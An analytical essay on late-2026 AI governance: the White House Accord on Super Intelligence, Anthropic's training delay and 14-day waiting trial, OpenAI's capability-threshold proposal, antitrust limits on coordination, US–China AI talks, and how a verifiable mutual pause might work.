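On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies promised four layers of oversight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: controls on their models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It also doesn't set a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

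None of the Accord's four layers limits how fast a company may advance, which probably made it easier to sign. Weeks after opposing a general slowdown, Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. The deadlines will let outsiders see which companies are late, but there is still no penalty for missing them. A new government task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities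 within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### New limits in November

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that the laboratories had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators who see only part of a company's work may miss the most serious violations.

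On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. It would wait longer if these improvements were not ready by January. Smaller research projects continued.

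Anthropic also began a trial in which, after training any model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research to make the next generation more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research sooner. Amodei wants a law that makes all frontier developers wait about 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The wait would give people time to study a new model before developers used it to help build its successor. If a developer finished such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8% of the interval and a 90-day wait about half. Developers could still use older models during the wait, so progress would not stop.

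His other proposals for legislation include mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators. Officials could block training or release if a model's safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. The proposal would limit how far AI surpasses people and let developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with a combination of perplexity and other tests. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Unlike a compute threshold, such a measure would reflect improvements from better algorithms. But nobody can measure a model's perplexity before training it. The result also depends on the test text, so developers would need to agree on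 that text and keep it out of their training data.

The two proposals could work together, since Amodei would limit how quickly a developer uses a new model to build the next one and OpenAI would limit how capable that next model may be. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still releasing models. Actualno reported that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan site's hostile account of Amodei's essay, Anthropic then put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

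### What competitors may lawfully agree

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers could accuse them of forming a cartel, much as four subscribers did in their September lawsuit. Good intentions are a poor defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

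A company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and hope that others follow. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. Joint safety standards are legally riskier, because courts may weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. Amodei admitted in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Trump's signature on the Accord does not solve this problem, because a president cannot exempt companies from antitrust law. A waiting period required by law would solve it, because developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other.

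### Talking past each other about China

Such a law would bind only companies within American reach, and many opponents of slowing down object that China would carry on. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is an imaginary dialogue about this objection. A supporter proposes a pause by America and China that each could check, and the opponent keeps replying that America must not pause alone. The supporter asks whether the worry is that China would refuse to sign, that it would sign and cheat, or that people would lose AI's benefits or the chatbots they already use, but the opponent ignores every question. In the payoff tables, the supporter is proposing the cell where both slow, while the opponent is objecting to the cell where only A does.

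The dialogue is satire by someone sympathetic to a pause, and it gives the opponent no good arguments. But Alexander shows that prominent campaigners do want a mutual pause. The group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. The researcher David Krueger proposes conditional commitments by company leaders, then by the United States and China, and finally an international pause.

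Supporters are not always so clear. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and could not wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A reader could easily take this to mean a pause by the United States alone. Amodei has been unclear too. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but this is no objection to a pause that those states would join. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, could also apply to a mutual pause. The blogger thezvi asked him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

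The objection about China also depends on the length of the delay. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up a substantial part of such a lead, about 12% to 23%, but the American laboratories would stay ahead. A two-year halt by America alone would probably let China overtake them.

### The US–China dialogue

In September Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

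The channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who fears that if one country's AI agents entered the other's critical infrastructure, the victim might think it was a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu said the channel's value would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

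Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

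Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Nothing announced by then would slow AI development in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What a mutual pause would need

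A verifiable agreement would have to define the training it limits and specify where inspectors should look. In Alexander's dialogue, the supporter suggests that each country monitor the other's data centres. The pause would start at a "red line" agreed in advance, and "green lines" would specify the control methods developers needed before resuming. Since people could keep using existing models, inspectors would have to tell data centres training new models from those answering users' questions, although both may use the same chips.

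Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The supporter claims that monitoring them would be less intrusive than nuclear inspections, but Alexander gives no calculation to support this. No court could fine either government, so the main penalty for cheating would be the other side resuming training. That would deter cheating only if inspectors detected it before the cheater gained a decisive lead.

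Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that countries could verify each other's compliance. A government could split a training run among undeclared sites, and better algorithms may eventually let developers train dangerous models in data centres too small to inspect. Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to verify between countries because it restricts what a developer uses a model for, so an inspector would have to see the company's internal research. American laboratories already hesitate to show this research to evaluators they have invited, and would be far less willing to show it to Chinese officials.

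China may also have less reason to agree than Alexander's supporter thinks. The supporter argues that China gains more from a pause because it is losing the race, but a pause could make its disadvantage permanent. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". Beijing has some grounds for suspicion, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. From an American point of view, these controls protect the lead that allows the US to slow down.

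This table compares the measures in place or under discussion in early December by the two factors that turned the first game into the second.

| Measure | What it slows | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Use of a new model to improve the next | Anthropic, with evaluators who have partial access | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, for 60 to 90 days | A government agency or approved outsiders | Officials could block training or release |
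| OpenAI's proposed standards | Progress past each capability threshold | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House Accord | Nothing directly | An auditor chosen by each company | None |
| US–China dialogue | Nothing so far | Nobody | None |

### Self-interest and outside pressure

Some critics think these proposals mainly protect the companies making them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules designed for laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would let the leading companies keep everyone else out. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which excludes most start-ups, but a small company that caught up would have to comply just as it became a serious competitor. Le Pogam also complained, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut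 it down. Amodei does want officials to follow clear procedures before they block a model, though this may not reassure someone who distrusts the officials.

Others find the proposals too weak. The blogger thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's attempt to lead encourages others to race. He argues that a developer could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law but reveals little. He points out that Anthropic wrote one set of safety rules to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another for its own use.

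The timing of events suggests what moved the companies. Competition seems the best explanation for Anthropic's retreat in February, since the new policy made pausing depend on the company's lead. Evidence mattered more in the summer. Altman called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training afterwards. But Google's steady releases suggest that evidence from one company's accident need not slow another.

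Employees also pressure their managers. Anthropic's recruits tell rival companies which safety practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei claims that the rivals then become more interested in adopting those practices.

Politics may have influenced the companies' ideas about legislation. Before the November elections, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. After Democrats won both chambers, Amodei said federal law should be "primarily" a floor for state law. He cited the urgency of the situation, but the change also suited the incoming majority. Trump's announcement of joint guardrails also followed his party's defeat and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace his cyber director.

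The effect of liability is harder to judge, because companies rarely admit that fear of a court changed their plans. Actualno linked to a report of another lawsuit, besides the subscribers', that sought to stop five companies from developing AI at all. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with safety laws.

Investors did not immediately react badly to Anthropic's delay. Its shares, which it had listed in November, rose 5% on the day Amodei published his second essay. Several software companies' shares fell that day because he had written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay. Anthropic is due to decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. If it goes ahead, outsiders will need its evaluators'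 findings to judge whether the safeguards had improved enough or competition had forced the decision.
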